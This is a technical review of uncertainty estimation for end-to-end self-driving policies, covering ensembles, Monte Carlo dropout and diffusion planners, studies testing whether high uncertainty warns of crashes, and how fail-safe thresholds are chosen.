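The average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693, both when the two networks make opposite predictions and when each gives even odds. The mutual information is above zero only when the networks disagree. More training data might resolve that disagreement, because at most one network can be right about how people drive there. Even odds from both networks may be correct if half of all drivers go left.

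Mutual information also depends on the number of samples, T, because it cannot exceed ln T. The limit is 0.69 for two networks and 4.85 for 128 dropout passes, so a threshold chosen with 128 passes may be higher than an ensemble of two can reach.

Michelmore and colleagues computed a third score, the variation ratio, which is the share of sampled networks whose most likely class differs from the most common choice. It doesn't measure how close each network's class probabilities were. Two networks that both output (0.51, 0.49) have a variation ratio of zero, as do two that both output (0.95, 0.05).

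### The obstacle in the middle of the road

Averaging steering angles can itself be dangerous. The Oxford paper gives the example of an obstacle in the middle of the road that a car can pass on either side. Suppose half of the recorded drivers steered 10 degrees left and the other half 10 degrees right. If a network always steers 10 degrees left, its squared error is 0 half of the time and 400 the other half, or 200 on average. If it steers straight ahead, the squared error is always 100. Training that minimises squared error therefore favours steering straight into the obstacle.

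The predictive variance reveals the problem when the averaging happens across the sampled networks, but not when it happens within each network during training. If half of the networks return 10 degrees left and the other half 10 degrees right, the mean points at the obstacle but the variance is high, so a trigger could stop the car. But if every network was trained with squared error on the same mixed recordings, each one returns an angle close to zero. The part of the variance that comes from differences between networks is then almost zero, and the car drives at the obstacle with no warning, however many networks are sampled.

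Steering classes avoid this because a network can give a high probability to both sides and a low one to the middle. The Oxford policy then takes the most likely class, which goes around the obstacle. Entropy is high here, while mutual information may be close to zero, which is reasonable because either side is safe. The choice could still flip between frames if the two probabilities are nearly equal, so the car needs a way to keep to one side.

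### Adding sensor noise to a trained network

A constant noise term treats a sharp image and a grainy one alike. Loquercio and colleagues replace it with noise computed for each image, using a network that engineers have already trained. Their method works as follows:

1. It describes every pixel by a normal distribution, with the measured value as the mean and the camera's known noise as the variance.
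2. It passes both numbers through the network layer by layer. For a unit that computes a weighted sum, the new mean is the weighted sum of the means, and the new variance is the sum of each variance times its squared weight. Most other common operations also have exact formulas.
3. It repeats the pass T times with dropout switched on. Pass t returns a mean μ_t and a variance v_t.
4. It adds the average noise to the disagreement between the passes:

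$$\sigma_{tot} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[v_t + (\mu_t - \bar{\mu})^2\right]$$

The policy does not need to have been trained with dropout. After training, the team tries 20 dropout rates and keeps the one whose computed variances best fit the actual errors.

The method was tested on recorded images from a real car, not in closed-loop driving, using 20 passes per image and a pixel noise of two grey levels. The variances were judged by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the estimated uncertainty matches the errors. The method scored −1.0, compared with −0.72 for ordinary Monte Carlo dropout, and had the same steering error. A network trained to output its own variance scored slightly better, at −1.1, but steered less accurately.

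The formulas treat the errors of different units as independent. If a unit adds two inputs that each have a variance of 2, the result has a variance of 4 when their errors are independent and 8 when they are identical. Glare or dirt on the lens affects many neighbouring pixels similarly, so the method could understate the uncertainty it causes. The method also covers only one type of aleatoric uncertainty, sensor noise. A sharp image of a pedestrian at the kerb has little sensor noise, even if it is hard to predict what the pedestrian will do.

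A learned variance can cover that case. The network has a second output for the variance σ², and training minimises

$$\frac{(y - \hat{y})^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\ln \sigma^2$$

where ŷ is the predicted value and y the recorded one. A large variance makes an error cheaper, but the second term charges for it, so the best value of σ² is the typical squared error for that type of input. This works for situations that are common and ambiguous in the training data. On an unfamiliar road, nothing in the training forces the variance to be large.

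### Planners that output paths

Planners that turn random noise into a path, as Alpamayo does, can propose passing an obstacle on the left or on the right without averaging the two. A diffusion planner, one common type, learns during training to recover recorded paths from copies with added noise. To plan, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in steps until a path remains.

Wintel, Høeg and colleagues (2025), in *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, built such a planner, EnDfuser, and tested it in CARLA. It generates 128 paths from each set of camera and laser-scanner readings, and the car follows one of them. Each path has eight points spaced a quarter of a second apart. The team computed a speed for each path from two points half a second apart and used the variance of the 128 speeds as the uncertainty score. For example, if half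 of the paths stop at a junction and half continue at 4 m/s, the score is 4.

Despite the name "ensemble diffusion", all 128 paths come from a single trained planner. A deep ensemble would have several planners with different weights. The law of total variance shows what is missing:

$$\text{Var}(a \mid x, D) = \mathbb{E}_w\!\left[\text{Var}(a \mid x, w)\right] + \text{Var}_w\!\left[\mathbb{E}(a \mid x, w)\right]$$

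The first term is the spread of actions a within each model, averaged over the plausible models, and represents aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the variation in the average action between models, and represents epistemic uncertainty. EnDfuser has only one set of weights, so it can estimate the spread within that model but not the variation between models. Wintel and colleagues acknowledge that variance alone cannot separate the two sources.

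The 100 most uncertain moments fit this reading. In 83 of them, the car was interacting with other road users, whose next move is often unpredictable. Missing route information was another cause. The planner receives only the next point on its route, so the 128 paths fanned out sideways when they extended beyond that point. More recordings of the same kind would not supply the missing route information.

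The team also added a rule that brakes when the speed variance is too high. With this rule, the driving score rose from 76.4 to 78.1 on one benchmark and fell from 62.6 to 61.9 on another. Neither change is convincing evidence that the rule affects the score, because the scores had a standard deviation of about 4 to 6 points between evaluations.

Training several planners would make the epistemic term measurable as the variance of their average paths, but this variance can miss a serious disagreement. Suppose one planner passes an obstacle on the left or the right with equal probability, while another drives straight at it. Both have the same average path, so the epistemic term is zero.

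Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, used a score that would notice this. They trained a true deep ensemble in which each member k can calculate the likelihood q that an expert driver would follow a proposed path y. The uncertainty of the path is the variance of its log-likelihood across members:

$$u(y) = \text{Var}_k\left[\log q(y \mid x, \theta_k)\right]$$

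where θ_k are the weights of member k. The straight path would be likely according to one planner and extremely unlikely according to the other, so its variance would be high.

The car can also use the ensemble to choose a safer path. Suppose three members give path A log-likelihoods of −1, −1 and −9, and path B −4, −4 and −5. Under an averaging rule the car would choose path A, but under a worst-case rule it would choose path B, which also has a far lower variance (0.2 instead of 14). Filos and colleagues tested both rules on recordings of real traffic in Boston. The average distance from the human driver's path was 3.64 metres with a single model, 3.39 with the averaging rule and 3.29 with the worst-case rule. They also tested the method in closed-loop driving in CARLA.

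### Very large models

Training a full ensemble takes much more compute for a vision-language-action model, which outputs actions and is built on a network trained on images and text. Alpamayo is a driving model of this type, but most work on measuring the uncertainty of such models comes from robotics. Many of them use flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which the network predicts a velocity that gradually moves a random starting point towards an action.

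Some scores use only one such model. *LM-X* (2026) adds a learned variance to the predicted velocity, with the same kind of loss as above, and states that this doesn't isolate epistemic uncertainty. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes the variety of all possible actions from the ambiguity remaining in the one being generated. At the obstacle, the final paths may vary widely, yet a half-generated path that already bends left may have little remaining ambiguity. Both quantities describe samples from a fixed model, so neither directly measures how much the model has yet to learn.

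Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, compare two models instead. They fine-tune the same pre-trained model twice, with the data in a different order each time. Both models then receive the same observation. The first generates an action in ten steps, and at each step s the computer also asks what velocity the second model would predict from the same intermediate point. The score is a weighted sum of the squared differences, and its basis is an exact formula for the divergence between two ideal flow models:

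$$D_{KL}(p^1 \,\|\, p^2) = \int_0^1 \frac{s}{1-s}\;\mathbb{E}\left\|u_s^1 - u_s^2\right\|^2 ds$$

Here u¹ and u² are the two velocities, and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ. The average divergence over all pairs of models is an upper bound on mutual information, but can be a loose one. In the two-action example, the divergence between the contradictory networks is 2.65, more than five times their mutual information of 0.49. The score is therefore better for ranking situations than for estimating mutual information. The two models also have the same pre-training, so they probably make some of the same mistakes.

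On one of the three policies tested, this score had a rank correlation of 0.71 with failure across tasks, compared with 0.31 for the entropy of the sampled actions. This is good evidence that, at least for robots handling objects, disagreement between models contains information that is missing from the spread of one model's samples.

### Perturbing the weights

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, avoid training a second model by adding random changes to the weights of the first. They change selected weight matrices by

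$$\Delta W = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d_{in}}}\,A B^{\top}$$

where σ sets the strength, d_in is the number of inputs to the layer, and A and B are narrow matrices of random numbers with 64 columns each. For a square matrix with 2,048 rows, this takes about 262,000 random numbers instead of 4.2 million. The robot compares the actions of the original model and four altered copies. All five start from the same generation noise, so any difference comes from the weights. Each copy also keeps its changes for the whole task, which makes its errors persist from step to step, as the errors of a real model would.

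The random changes used to make the altered copies ignore the data, so the copies are not samples from a posterior, which would be narrow in the directions that the data determine well and wide in the others. The result also depends on σ, the strength of the changes. For one model, the best value was 0.6 in simulation but 0.1 on a real robot arm, where a value of 0.3 separated failures from successes worse than chance. The method needs no training, but the team used ten failed attempts by the real robot to choose σ. Collecting such failures with a car would be much more dangerous.

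A Laplace approximation does take the data into account. It places a normal distribution around the trained weights, narrower in directions where a small change would fit the data much worse. Engineers can add it to the last layer of a finished network without retraining. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* notes that this last-layer version covers only one peak of the posterior and, like the Oxford networks, leaves out uncertainty in the earlier layers.

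### Measuring distance from the training data

Keller and colleagues leave the weights alone and measure how much a new observation resembles the training data. They take the internal features z that the policy computes for the observation and compare them with the features Z of stored training observations, using the variance formula of a Gaussian process:

$$u(z) = 1 - k(z, Z)\,(K + \lambda I)^{-1}\,k(Z, z)$$

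The function k measures the similarity between two observations and falls from 1 to 0 as the distance between them grows. K contains the similarities between the stored observations, and λ is a small constant. With a single stored observation and λ = 0.001, the score is 0.001 for an identical input, 0.75 for an input with a similarity of 0.5, and close to 1 for a distant input. The calculation needs no recorded actions and doesn't change the policy. Separate scores for the camera and the instruction can also show which input is unfamiliar.

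In a simulated robot benchmark, the best version of this score ranked tasks by failure about as well as the two-model method of Römer and colleagues, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.75, and was up to about 50 times faster. Counting each task's training demonstrations did at least as well, with a correlation of 0.82, so the test mainly measured how well a method recognises tasks with little training data. An unfamiliar observation, such as a new building beside an ordinary road, may be harmless. The score also misses dangerous changes that don't affect the policy's features.

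None of these three methods for robot policies was tested on driving in its paper. Lee and Har used both simulated and real robots, as did Römer and colleagues, while Keller and colleagues used only simulation. The Gaussian process would also need changes to handle driving data. Its exact calculation is practical for about 10,000 stored observations, but EnDfuser's training set has about 555,000 samples, and a full similarity matrix would have about 308 billion entries. Engineers would have to store only a small part of the data or use an approximation, and either could make a rare but familiar situation look new.

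## Testing whether high uncertainty warns of failures

A trigger needs an uncertainty score that rises before the policy fails, early enough for the car to respond, and stays low the rest of the time. None of the methods in the previous section guarantees this, so researchers test it by experiment:

1. They let a policy drive and compute the score for every camera image.
2. They mark each failure, such as a crash or a departure from the road.
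3. They fix a warning window, for example the third second before each failure.
4. They take similar windows from drives in which nothing went wrong.
5. They compare the score in every window with a threshold.

A high uncertainty score counts as a hit if it comes before a failure and as a false alarm if it comes during normal driving, while a low score before a failure counts as a miss. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of failures preceded by an alarm. The false positive rate is the share of normal driving windows with an alarm, and precision is the share of all alarms that came before a failure.

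Lowering the uncertainty threshold detects more failures but also produces more false alarms. To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen normal moment. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 when every failure scores higher than every normal moment.

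### Crash prediction at 15 mph

Michelmore and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2018, using a simple driving simulator from Udacity. They compared the predictive variance of a network that predicts steering angles with the mutual information of one that predicts steering classes.

The first test used 200 still images. On each image, the researchers drew a straight line in the network's predicted steering direction, about the distance driven in three seconds, and labelled the prediction unsafe if the line left the road. Mutual information had an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for variance. At the chosen threshold, mutual information flagged 81% of the unsafe predictions and 28% of the safe ones. The two scores came from different networks, which may explain part of the gap in AUC.

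In the driving test, the car went round a track at about 15 mph, and the team checked the uncertainty score one to six seconds before each crash. The score worked best three seconds ahead, when mutual information with a suitable threshold flagged 73% of crashes, but also 28% of normal moments. The team picked the threshold and measured these rates on the same data, so the results on new crashes would probably be worse.

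A false positive rate of 28% would put the car on alert for more than a quarter of ordinary driving. Precision depends on how rare crashes are. If one window in 1,000 comes before a crash, these rates produce about 380 false alarms for every crash predicted.

For the five crashes whose timing the paper lists, the score first crossed the threshold 3.5 to 7.5 seconds before impact and reached its clearest peak 1.2 to 5.2 seconds before impact. The early crossings may not be real warnings, because a score that is often high in normal driving will sometimes be high seven seconds before a crash by chance. The team called its results preliminary.

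### Ensembles, dropout and two rival monitors

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, carried out a much larger test in the same simulator, at 30 mph. They used DAVE-2, the network that Nvidia later called PilotNet, and trained it on about 32,000 images of sunny driving. The test data contained 265 failures from more than 70 simulated drives, in three groups:

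- **Extreme weather:** 21 laps with rain, snow or fog, by day or night.
- **Moderate weather:** 30 laps in milder rain, snow or fog, without large changes in brightness.
- **Faulty networks:** drives in sunshine by networks with deliberate defects, such as inadequate training.

The team took the highest score in each one-second window and compared it with a threshold fitted to sunny driving. They tested deep ensembles of 2 to 120 networks and Monte Carlo dropout with 2 to 128 passes against two existing monitors that Tonella and Stocco had helped develop.

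SelfOracle, one of these monitors, checks the input images with an autoencoder and uses nothing from the driving network. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. After training on normal images, it rebuilds familiar views well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large rebuilding error can act as a warning. ThirdEye, the other monitor, maps the parts of the image that most influenced the steering and turns that map into a score. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) also used such maps. It trained a second network to predict PilotNet's steering error, and the predictions were better when this network received the maps instead of the camera images.

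Grewal and colleagues ranked the methods by F3, which combines precision P and recall R but gives recall more weight, because a missed failure is worse than a false alarm:

$$F_3 = \frac{10\,P\,R}{9P + R}$$

F3 is 87% for a monitor that catches every failure with 40% precision, but 43% for one that catches 40% of failures with no false alarms.

The table shows the results in percent, averaged over windows one, two and three seconds before failure.

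| Method | Precision | Recall | F3 overall | F3, extreme weather | F3, moderate weather | F3, faulty networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 78 | 94 | 90 | 87 | 89 | 93 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 79 | 96 | 92 | 87 | 93 | 95 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 96 | 94 | 94 | 100 | 90 | 93 |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 37 | 92 | 76 | 71 | 67 | 90 |
| SelfOracle | 60 | 79 | 75 | 92 | 76 | 57 |
| ThirdEye | 24 | 88 | 66 | 66 | 47 | 84 |

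The ensembles did best overall and were statistically significantly better than SelfOracle and ThirdEye. Dropout was not significantly better than SelfOracle. Doubling the number of passes from 64 to 128 raised dropout's F3 only from 73% to 74%, and precision stayed below 40%. More passes give a more accurate estimate of the spread that dropout produces, but they can't make that spread a better predictor of failures.

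The F3 scores obscure how many false alarms the small ensembles raised in extreme weather. The ensembles of 5 and 10 networks caught every failure there, but their precision was only 42%, or about 1.4 false alarms for every correct one. The ensemble of 50 raised no false alarms in the same conditions.

F3 also penalizes monitors only lightly for raising the alarm too often. A monitor that always raises the alarm has a recall of 100%. If one window in five comes before a failure, this monitor has a precision of 20% and an F3 of 71%, higher than ThirdEye's average.

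Warnings were less reliable the earlier they came before a failure. The 50-network ensemble's average F3 was 100% one second before failure, 99% at two seconds and 84% at three. In moderate weather, its recall fell from 100% at one second to 70% at three. The team considers three seconds enough to avoid a failure at 30 mph, so reliability drops at the lead time where a warning would be most useful.

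Ensembles were also fast. On a desktop processor with eight cores, five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image and 50 took 17.7. Dropout took 13.6 milliseconds with 32 passes and 46.9 with 128, while SelfOracle took 12.8. ThirdEye was about 105 times slower than an ensemble because it computes a map for every image. These times don't apply to current planners, which are much larger. A DAVE-2 network takes up 4.7 megabytes, whereas five copies of Alpamayo 2 Edge would have ten billion parameters.

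### Detecting snow or detecting danger

In the extreme-weather laps, the unfamiliar conditions last for the whole drive. A monitor that only recognised snow would therefore give a high score thirty seconds before a failure as well as three seconds before. This may be why the ensembles' F3 didn't fall between one and three seconds in these laps, as it did in the other two groups. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), which introduced SelfOracle, found signs of trouble up to about six seconds ahead. It cautioned that this might be partly because the weather on the tracks was designed to worsen steadily.

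In the 2024 test by Grewal and colleagues, the ensembles' high precision in bad weather is hard to interpret because the paper is unclear about where false alarms were counted. The methods section describes counting them in sunny drives, but the results section describes precision as measured in abnormal conditions. If only false alarms from sunny drives counted, a snow detector could score perfectly without distinguishing a safe snowy road from a dangerous one.

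The faulty networks are a better test because they drove in familiar sunny conditions. On these networks, SelfOracle's F3 dropped to 57%, as expected for a monitor designed to detect unusual images, while the ensembles scored between 93% and 95%.

Even this result is limited, because the networks that measured the uncertainty were not the ones that drove off the road. The failures came from existing recordings of drives, and the team trained new networks for the ensembles and for dropout. An ensemble of sound networks may disagree because a faulty policy has steered the car so close to the edge of the road that the view is rare in the training data. That disagreement would be useful in a separate monitor, but it doesn't establish that a faulty policy's own uncertainty would reveal its faults. If all members of the ensemble had learned from the same inadequate data, they might have agreed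 on the wrong steering angle.

The test's 265 failures also provide less evidence than 265 independent failures would, because many of them happened on the same laps, in the same weather and with the same network driving. The team reported each method at the settings that worked best on this data, so all the scores are somewhat optimistic.

### What a lane-keeping test leaves out

Both Udacity studies tested lane-keeping on a track without traffic or pedestrians. Drifting off a road usually takes a few seconds, and the camera view becomes steadily more unusual as the car nears the edge. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van may cause no such gradual change, so good results on a track are weak evidence that uncertainty would warn of failures on a city street.

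Speed matters as well. Suppose a warning comes t seconds before the car would reach a hazard at constant speed v, and the car can brake at a rate a. The time left before it must start braking is

$$t_{left} = t - \frac{v}{2a}$$

because the hazard is vt metres away and the car needs v²/2a metres to stop. With a three-second warning and firm braking at 6 m/s², the car has 2.4 seconds to spare at 15 mph and 1.9 seconds at 30 mph, but only 0.4 seconds at 70 mph. On a slippery road where it can brake at only 3 m/s², a three-second warning at 70 mph comes too late to stop. Michelmore and colleagues left higher speeds to future work.

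Whether a failure occurs can depend on the simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) ran the same lane-keeping policies in several simulators and sometimes got different results. In one case, a policy called TCP went straight on at a sharp left turn followed by a sharp right turn in two simulators, one of them Udacity's, but stayed in its lane in the others. The same warning would therefore count as a hit in those two simulators and as a false alarm in the others.

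### Tests with traffic and newer planners

More recent studies fill some of these gaps, although none repeats the full 2024 comparison with traffic.

Wintel and colleagues found that seven of EnDfuser's 100 most uncertain scenes in CARLA traffic contained a collision and nine more contained other unsafe behaviour, such as cutting off traffic or stopping for no reason. They could see no cause for the uncertainty in 17 scenes. They also report that the planner failed to anticipate some dangerous situations. Because they selected scenes by high uncertainty, the sample cannot be used to estimate how often collisions or other unsafe behaviour occurred without high uncertainty.

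*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), from Mercedes-Benz and the University of Freiburg, reports a much larger simulation, in which a trained policy controlled up to 32 road users at once in scenes based on recorded traffic. The researchers measured uncertainty with five dropout passes and sorted the simulated road users into ten equal groups by uncertainty score. In the least uncertain group, 1.01% collided, left the road or failed to finish, compared with 14.96% in the most uncertain group.

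The score is therefore clearly related to danger in traffic. It would still be a poor trigger, because about 85% of the most uncertain group had no failure. The policy also received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles as numbers instead of camera images, so the test did not measure uncertainty in seeing them. Training may also have affected the result, because the team rewarded half of the simulated road users for making their neighbours more uncertain.

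*Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) tested Hydra-MDP, a planner that uses cameras and a laser scanner, on NAVSIM's recordings of real traffic. Hydra-MDP scores each of 8,192 possible paths. The team grouped a sample of 100 paths into five directions, from sharp left to sharp right, and computed the entropy of the total scores. This entropy measures how evenly a single network's scores are spread across the directions, so it does not isolate epistemic uncertainty.

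With the threshold at half of the maximum entropy, the method caught 62.8% of failures and classified 73.6% of all frames correctly. Only 15.6% of frames were failures, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would have been right 84.4% of the time. These figures imply a false positive rate of about 24% and a precision of about 32%. Accuracy is a poor measure of a safety monitor because it treats missed failures and false alarms as equally bad, but false alarms in about a quarter of safe frames are still a serious problem.

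*Centaur* defines a failure as a frame with a driving score of zero. If 15.6% of frames had scored zero, the planner's average score on this benchmark could not have exceeded 84.4 out of 100, but it was 90.3. The failure test must have used different frames or a different definition, so the derived rates are only a rough guide.

Two further studies suggest that other information can predict failures better. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) presents a method that forecasts where the car might go next, looks for near misses, and varies the scenario around each one. In CARLA, the method exposed 38% more failures than an existing failure predictor. A near miss is a more direct sign of danger than an unusual image, although the method is for finding faults before deployment, not for warning a moving car.

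In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) compared several monitors for VAD, an end-to-end planner, on the nuScenes recordings of real traffic. They counted a frame as a failure if the planned path averaged more than two metres from the human driver's or led to a collision that the human had avoided. One type of monitor, much like the distance score of Keller and colleagues, measured how unusual the network's internal features were compared with those from training. It was almost useless for predicting failures, with an AUC of 0.50 for image features and 0.53 for features of the overhead view.

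A small network trained on examples of failures did far better. Using only the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path, it reached an AUC of 0.90. Adding the planner's internal features did not measurably improve the result. But the network mostly predicted distance from the human's path, which is a poor predictor of closed-loop driving performance. The AUC fell to about 0.70 when failure was defined as passing within a metre of another road user.

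All these results come from simulations or recordings. Michelmore et al. and Grewal et al. both left tests on real vehicles to future work.

### How a policy can be wrong and confident

Every study above includes missed warnings. Some occur because the uncertainty score rises too briefly, as in a simulated collision with a pedestrian that *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes. In others, the score never rises. For example, Sima and colleagues show a scene in which their planner is confident in a bad path. *Centaur* adjusts the network during the drive to reduce its uncertainty, but it couldn't change the choice here because the uncertainty was already low.

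An approximate posterior that is too narrow can cause confident errors if it understates uncertainty more on unfamiliar roads than on familiar ones. If it understated all uncertainty by the same factor, the trigger would still work, since engineers could lower the threshold by that factor. Suppose the correct variance is 1 on a highway and 4 on a dirt track. An approximation that gives 0.5 and 2 still separates the two roads, but one that gives 0.5 for both provides no warning on the dirt track.

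The members of a deep ensemble can also share an error. Let y* be the correct steering angle and suppose network m returns

$$y_m = y^* + b + e_m$$

where b is an error common to all the networks and e_m is an individual error with an average of zero and a variance of s². With M networks, the expected squared error of their average is

$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{M}$$

Suppose all the networks in an ensemble share a steering error b, and each also has an independent error with mean zero and standard deviation s. The expected variance between their outputs is s², which does not depend on b. If b is 5 degrees and s is half a degree, the networks agree closely while all of them steer about 5 degrees off course. Averaging over more networks reduces only the independent part of the error.

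Networks in an ensemble are likely to make the same errors when they all learn from the same recordings. In the 2024 test, the networks in an ensemble had the same design and sunny training images, and differed only in their starting weights and the order of the data. If a road marking in those images always came before a left bend, every network could learn to turn left at the marking, and they would agree on turning left even where the road went straight.

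When the early layers are fixed, the sampled layers after them can't react to anything the early layers discard, such as a fallen cyclist in an otherwise ordinary street. The image monitor that Advani and colleagues tested could also lose such details, because it averages each feature over the whole image and a small object barely changes the average.

The 2024 test by Grewal and colleagues doesn't measure this effect, because they put dropout between all the layers of the network and trained every layer of each ensemble member separately. A design that uses less compute by making only the last layer Bayesian may perform worse than their results suggest.

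### Uncertainty under distribution shift

Bayesian theory gives a reason to expect more uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, and it can explain why the methods differ. A feature x may be zero in every training image, for example if it is the output of a unit that responds only to snow. The training data then contain no information about the weight w that multiplies x. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for w is the same as its prior. On a snowy road x is no longer zero, and the product wx adds x²σ² to the variance of the unit that receives it, where σ² is the prior variance of w.

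A deep ensemble can behave similarly. Fitting the training data doesn't require changing w, so each network may keep its own random starting value, and the networks disagree when snow appears. This disagreement fades if training also shrinks unused weights towards zero, as many methods do.

Monte Carlo dropout has only one value for w and switches the unit on or off. At a dropout rate of 5%, the best rate in the 2024 test, the resulting variance is only about a twentieth of w²x². Dropout also makes familiar features vary, so the new feature doesn't stand out much. This may partly explain why dropout did much worse than ensembles in changed weather (an F3 of 67% to 71%, compared with 87% to 100%) but nearly as well on faulty networks in sunshine.

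That comparison is useful evidence about distribution shift, though only for one small network and one kind of shift. It also covers only approximate methods and leaves out Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which comes closest to the true posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's wider predictions might give better warnings, but the Oxford team blamed the same wide spread for the method's poor driving at the roundabout. Using separate networks for driving and monitoring would avoid that conflict, but the measured uncertainty would then be that of a network that isn't in control.

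Grewal and colleagues answer doubts about uncertainty methods by pointing to their consistency. SelfOracle did well in extreme weather and ThirdEye did well on faulty networks, but only the ensembles did well in all three groups, and an ensemble of five networks did nearly as well as one of 50. Grewal and colleagues conclude that uncertainty is a viable basis for fail-safe mechanisms. The results support this for lane keeping with a small network, though false alarms in extreme weather remain a concern.

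Another reply is that poor results often reflect a poor uncertainty score. Wintel and colleagues suggest that entropy might use the planner's 128 paths better than variance, because variance can't show whether the paths form separate groups. *Centaur* provides some evidence that the choice of score matters. On the same planner, the entropy of the five directions caught 62.8% of failures, while a score based on differences between the planner's safety and progress ratings caught 41.3%.

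Advani and colleagues found that unusual features predicted failures at close to chance level, but they tested this on ordinary validation drives from the same collection as the training data, without a deliberate change of weather or place. Few frames may have been truly unfamiliar, and most failures probably had other causes. The result is evidence against using unfamiliarity to predict everyday planning errors, but it does not show how well an unfamiliarity score would work after a large shift from the training data.

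The trained monitor that did so well in the same study needs many examples of failure to learn from, whereas engineers can set an ensemble's threshold using normal driving alone. The monitor may have learned nothing that helps it detect a type of failure nobody has recorded yet, but an ensemble can still respond if its members disagree.

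## Setting the threshold that triggers a fail-safe action

Even a good uncertainty score is of little use to a car until someone has chosen the threshold at which it leaves normal driving.

### Decision confidence and three levels of warning

The Oxford team that wrote *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* based its trigger mainly on decision confidence. This is the share of sampled networks whose output lies close to the action the car has chosen. For an image x, a chosen steering angle π(x) and a tolerance ε, it is

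$$c(x) = P\big(|f_w(x) - \pi(x)| \le \varepsilon\big)$$

where f_w(x) is the angle from a network with weights w drawn from the posterior. If 80 of 100 sampled networks come within ε of the chosen angle, the confidence is 0.8. At an obstacle where half of the networks steer left and half steer right, it is about 0.5, whichever side the car picks. A confidence value means little without ε, because a wider tolerance counts more networks as agreeing.

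The team combined decision confidence with mutual information in three levels of warning:

| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| Confidence of 0.7 or more, but mutual information above 0.45 | Slow down |
| Confidence below 0.7 | Slow down and alert the operator |
| Confidence below 0.6 | Brake and tell the operator to take over |

The mutual information threshold detects some disagreements among the networks that a confidence threshold alone would miss. Suppose 80% of the networks are certain that the car should go straight and 20% are certain that it should turn. The confidence is 0.8, which is too high to trigger a fail-safe action, but the mutual information is 0.50, which is high enough to make the car slow down.

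To choose the thresholds, the team ran the policy in the CARLA simulator without the trigger and watched how its uncertainty changed near an obstacle. They preferred this closed-loop test to recorded data. They then tested the trigger with the car starting 40 metres from an obstacle. In unfamiliar conditions, the policy trained by variational inference had an estimated safety probability of 0.00 without the trigger and 0.90 with it, each with an error margin of 0.05. In the conditions it was trained on, the probability was 1.00 and the car never stopped to hand over control.

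That is a large improvement, but the test was easy. It used one obstacle on one road, and the team had already seen the uncertainty rise on the approach to it. The same three numbers might work much worse at a junction.

The car also has to estimate its confidence from a limited number of networks. By the sample formula given earlier, an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence requires 738 networks for every image. Even then, true values of 0.6 and 0.7 can both produce an estimate of 0.65, so the estimate only just separates the two thresholds. The formula is conservative, and an ordinary binomial calculation for values near 0.65 gives about 350 networks. But with 128 networks, the number of dropout passes Michelmore and colleagues used, the formula gives an error of up to 0.12, which is more than the gap between the thresholds. An ensemble of five can return only multiples of 0.2, so a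 change in one network's output could take the car from normal driving to an alert, and a change in a second could make it brake.

### Picking a point on the curve

With examples of both failures and normal driving, engineers can calculate the hit rate and the false alarm rate at each threshold and choose the combination they prefer. Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Gating Before Commitment*, chose the threshold with the largest difference between the two rates. Their system uses a small language model to infer what other vehicles intend, and it blocks the car's planned manoeuvre when the plan seems to conflict with those intentions. On recordings of real traffic, the system detected 63.2% of conflicts at this threshold and raised false alarms in 34.5% of the other cases.

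Maximising the difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate gives a percentage point of each equal weight. That is hard to defend for a car, because normal moments vastly outnumber dangerous ones and a crash does far more harm than a needless stop. An alternative is to cap the false-alarm rate and choose the threshold with the highest hit rate within that cap. Chahine, Abanes and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Stress*, allowed false alarms in at most 10% of safe scenarios. Their monitor measures how hard a conventional planner has to work to keep clear of other vehicles. In a simulator, with a car about half a metre long, it warned in time of 69% of the collisions that braking could still have prevented.

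To avoid optimistic results, Chahine and colleagues set their thresholds on 500 scenarios and tested them on 2,000 others. *AutoAgent0* reserved 40 simulated routes for setting the threshold of an uncertainty monitor and left them out of the comparison.

### Fitting a curve to normal driving

Grewal and colleagues set their thresholds without failure data, which is hard to collect. They took the highest score from each window of sunny driving and fitted a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve with shape and scale parameters, to those scores. They then set the threshold at the score that a chosen share of normal windows should stay below, trying shares from 95% to 99.999%.

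If the threshold is set so that 95% of one-second windows of normal driving score below it, a false alarm occurs about every 20 seconds. At 99.9%, one occurs about every 17 minutes, and at 99.999%, about every 28 hours. The team fitted the curve to only three sunny simulations, so the highest thresholds depend on the assumed shape of its tail. If the real scores have a heavier tail, there would be many more false alarms than the curve predicts.

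The best share also differed between methods, at 99.9% for the ensembles, 99% for dropout and 95% for ThirdEye. The team found these values by comparing results on the recorded failures, so engineers still need failures to judge whether a threshold is good.

### Learning the threshold

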